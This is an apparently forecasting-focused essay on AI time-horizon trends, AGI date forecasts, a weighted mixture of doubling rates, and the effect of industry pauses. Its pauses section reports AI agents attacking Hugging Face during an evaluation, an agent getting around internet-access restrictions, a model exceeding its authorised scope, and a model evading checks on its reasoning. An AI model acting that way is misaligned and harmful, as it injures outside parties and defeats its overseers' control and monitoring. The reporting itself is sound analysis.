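OpenAI's researchers also said people had come up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some pretraining specialists had developed ideas with agents, and one said an agent had suggested important ones. Another still trusted their own judgement about which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

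Unreleased models strengthen the case for acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, which the unreleased models rule out. He still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development.

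In an earlier assessment of its *AI 2027* scenario, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI's speed-up of research had reached only 17% of the level predicted for that point, while the overall score was 65%, according to Second Thoughts. If METR is right, AI is now speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario. The forecasts were first too high and then too low within about 18 months, which suggests giving the project's present dates wide margins. Models' time horizons have meanwhile stayed well below the project's predicted curve, so a large measured speed-up in research evidently doesn't require fast horizon growth.

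### Forecasters who expect slower progress

In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+", which fits his arguments about poor returns to reinforcement learning and the rising cost of running agents. *METR Time Horizons* also forecasts a slowdown, but still describes the trend as suggestive of AGI in about three years, around 2029.

According to Mother Jones, critics of the 2027 dates also stress that recent gains came with huge increases in money and computing power that may not continue. They also doubt that better AI research skills would be enough to set off runaway progress. A forecaster who accepts the first objection should lengthen the doubling time from the year the money runs out. The second objection affects forecasts of superintelligence much more than forecasts of month-long tasks, which don't depend on runaway progress.

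Forecasts of general AI vary more than forecasts of horizons, partly because their definitions do.

| Forecast | What is to arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
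| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |

Metaculus is a website that pools its users' predictions, and more than 1,800 users answered each of these questions. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record. Its dates are medians that assume AGI arrives before 2100. Its standard for AGI demands very high reliability and breadth, since a single occupation in which AI does worse than the best tenth of professionals would postpone the date. An AI system could complete month-long software tasks twenty years earlier without contradicting its forecasts. The survey also predates METR's report on Anthropic, and the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

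Anthropic's forecast is the closest to its deadline. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* confirms that the company still held roughly this view in September 2025. The forecast has come close to being met in mathematics, where thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the field's most famous open problems. However, the forecast covers most disciplines, and in November 2026 METR still found human researchers in control of Anthropic's research.

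Cotra put a 10% probability on AI research being fully automated in 2026, with no people needed to come up with ideas or carry them out. With a few weeks of the year left, it looks like this will not happen. But she has become more alarmed about the near future. Mother Jones quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year".

### A mixture of three growth rates

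One way to combine these views is to assign a probability to each growth rate and see what date results. The probabilities here are only illustrative:

- 50% that horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, because AI speeds up research enough to make up for any shortage. Faisal reports the same doubling time for METR's November 2026 update.
- 30% that the doubling time returns to 7 months, for instance because the rapid gains from reinforcement learning run out.
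- 20% that it rises to 14 months, which is what the proportional rule gives if the growth rate of compute halves and AI research feedback does nothing to help.

At these rates, the 3.38 doublings from 16 hours to a work-month take 12.2, 23.7 and 47.4 months, so the average is

$$0.5 \times 12.2 + 0.3 \times 23.7 + 0.2 \times 47.4 \approx 22.7\ \text{months}$$

Counting from April 2026, the three dates are April 2027, spring 2028 and spring 2030, and their weighted average is about March 2028. The average is a poor guide to the most likely date, April 2027, which has half of the probability. The slow case has only a fifth of the probability but adds 9.5 months to the 22.7-month average, more than either of the other cases.

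Different weights move the average a long way.

| Weight on 3.6, 7 and 14 months | Average time from 16 hours |
|---|---|
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 16 months |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 23 months |
| One third each | 28 months |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 33 months |

Every ten percentage points of weight moved from the fastest rate to the slowest adds 3.5 months to the average. An error in the starting horizon can shift the average more. ErnestScribbler tested an error of a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, which would move the average by about eight months in either direction.

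The slow case also assumes that the shortage began in April 2026, and it did not. Suppose instead that horizons in this case double every 7 months for two years and only then slow to 14. They reach a work-month after 23.7 months, just before the shortage begins. The slow case then gives the same date as the middle one, and the average falls from 23 months to 18. For tasks that take longer to reach, a late shortage still matters:

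| Starting point | 3.6 months | 7 months | 14 months | Average | Average if the shortage starts after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success (16 hours, April 2026) | 12 | 24 | 47 | 23 | 18 |
| METR's tasks, 80% success (4 hours, April 2026) | 19 | 38 | 75 | 36 | 31 |
| Requests from OpenAI's researchers, 50% success (2 hours 13 minutes, October 2026) | 22 | 44 | 87 | 42 | 37 |

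All figures are months from the starting date. In the last row, the average date is spring 2030, or late 2029 if the shortage comes later. Both are later than spring 2029, the date implied by steady five-month doublings, because the mixture includes some chance of a much slower rate.

Results since April could in principle change the weights. By late November, a 16-hour horizon would have grown to about 70 hours at the fastest rate, 34 hours at the middle rate and 23 hours at the slowest. Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours fits the middle rate best. But GPT-6 Astra came out in September, when the fastest rate gives 42 hours, very close to a horizon of about one work week. Someone who trusted Todd's figure enough to consider it twice as likely under the middle rate as under either of the others would change the weights to about 38% for the fastest rate, 46% for the middle and 15% for the slowest.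 The average would stay at 23 months, but the most likely date would move from April 2027 to spring 2028.

### Pauses and calls to slow down

None of these rates accounts for a decision to slow down. Lifland and colleagues explicitly assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", although AI companies held back some of their work in 2026.

In August, OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a July evaluation. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said the same month that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it was pausing all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters then cited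 a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

By late November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, so the public waited weeks longer for a new model, not quarters. thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it is the first model OpenAI has released to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI increased monitoring instead of holding the model back, even though in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading checks on its reasoning.

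A two-week pause barely affects the forecast. If every developer paused and progress slipped by the full two weeks, horizons would be about 9% shorter at the fastest growth rate. If only one developer paused, another might release the best model in the meantime, so there could be no delay.

A three-month halt in all AI development would delay every projected date by three months, whatever the doubling time. At the fastest rate, the time horizon on METR's tasks would reach a work-month in July 2027 instead of April. Pausing only large training runs would cause a shorter delay, because researchers could keep improving methods and new chips would keep arriving. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the stock of chips grows by about a quarter in three months, and the first model trained after the pause could make up much of the delay.

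METR's estimates imply that Anthropic moves at about 1.9 times its old pace with AI and 1.2 times without it. If the company switched off its research agents for three months but people carried on with everything else, it would make as much progress as it now makes in about 1.9 months, a delay of just over one month. OpenAI's September pause covered tool use by its most capable models, so the company may have lost some of its agents' help with research as well as training time.

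Unlike a temporary pause, a slowdown causes a delay that grows with the number of doublings left. Suppose developers agreed to slow down so that each doubling took twice as long from January 2027. At the fastest rate, the time horizon on METR's tasks would reach a work-month about three months late. The horizon on requests from OpenAI's researchers, which normally doubles every five months, would reach it in autumn 2031 instead of spring 2029.

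In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to pace their progress, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed a slowdown. Later that month, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but he promised never to "stifle" AI. Without government backing, a company that slows down alone risks losing its lead.

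Forecasters who predict early dates want much more than the companies have offered. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. According to thezvi, he thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. This is a forecast of what very capable AI might do, not of when it will complete a month-long task. Mother Jones describes such short dates as outliers even among people who worry about AI takeover.

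Since October, developers and politicians have worked mainly on how to monitor and regulate progress. OpenAI proposed using pretraining loss to measure the pace of development, and a group of senators called for action on AI. thezvi writes in *AI #197* that Amodei published a second essay with five elements for AI legislation, and that OpenAI agreed to let in some outside evaluators. Anthropic is giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. OpenAI reports that the working time its researchers documented on safety and alignment grew by 77% from January to September. Some of that increase came from existing researchers changing their work, which may slow OpenAI's other research slightly.

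These measures would make it easier to check whether companies were keeping to an agreed pace, but they don't set that pace. A modest allowance for a pause therefore seems reasonable. A 30% chance of a six-month halt before models reach a work-month adds 1.8 months to the mixture's average, about half as much as moving ten percentage points of probability from the fastest growth rate to the slowest. A longer halt would add more to the average, and it would leave the 2027 forecasts untested because they apply only to a world without one.
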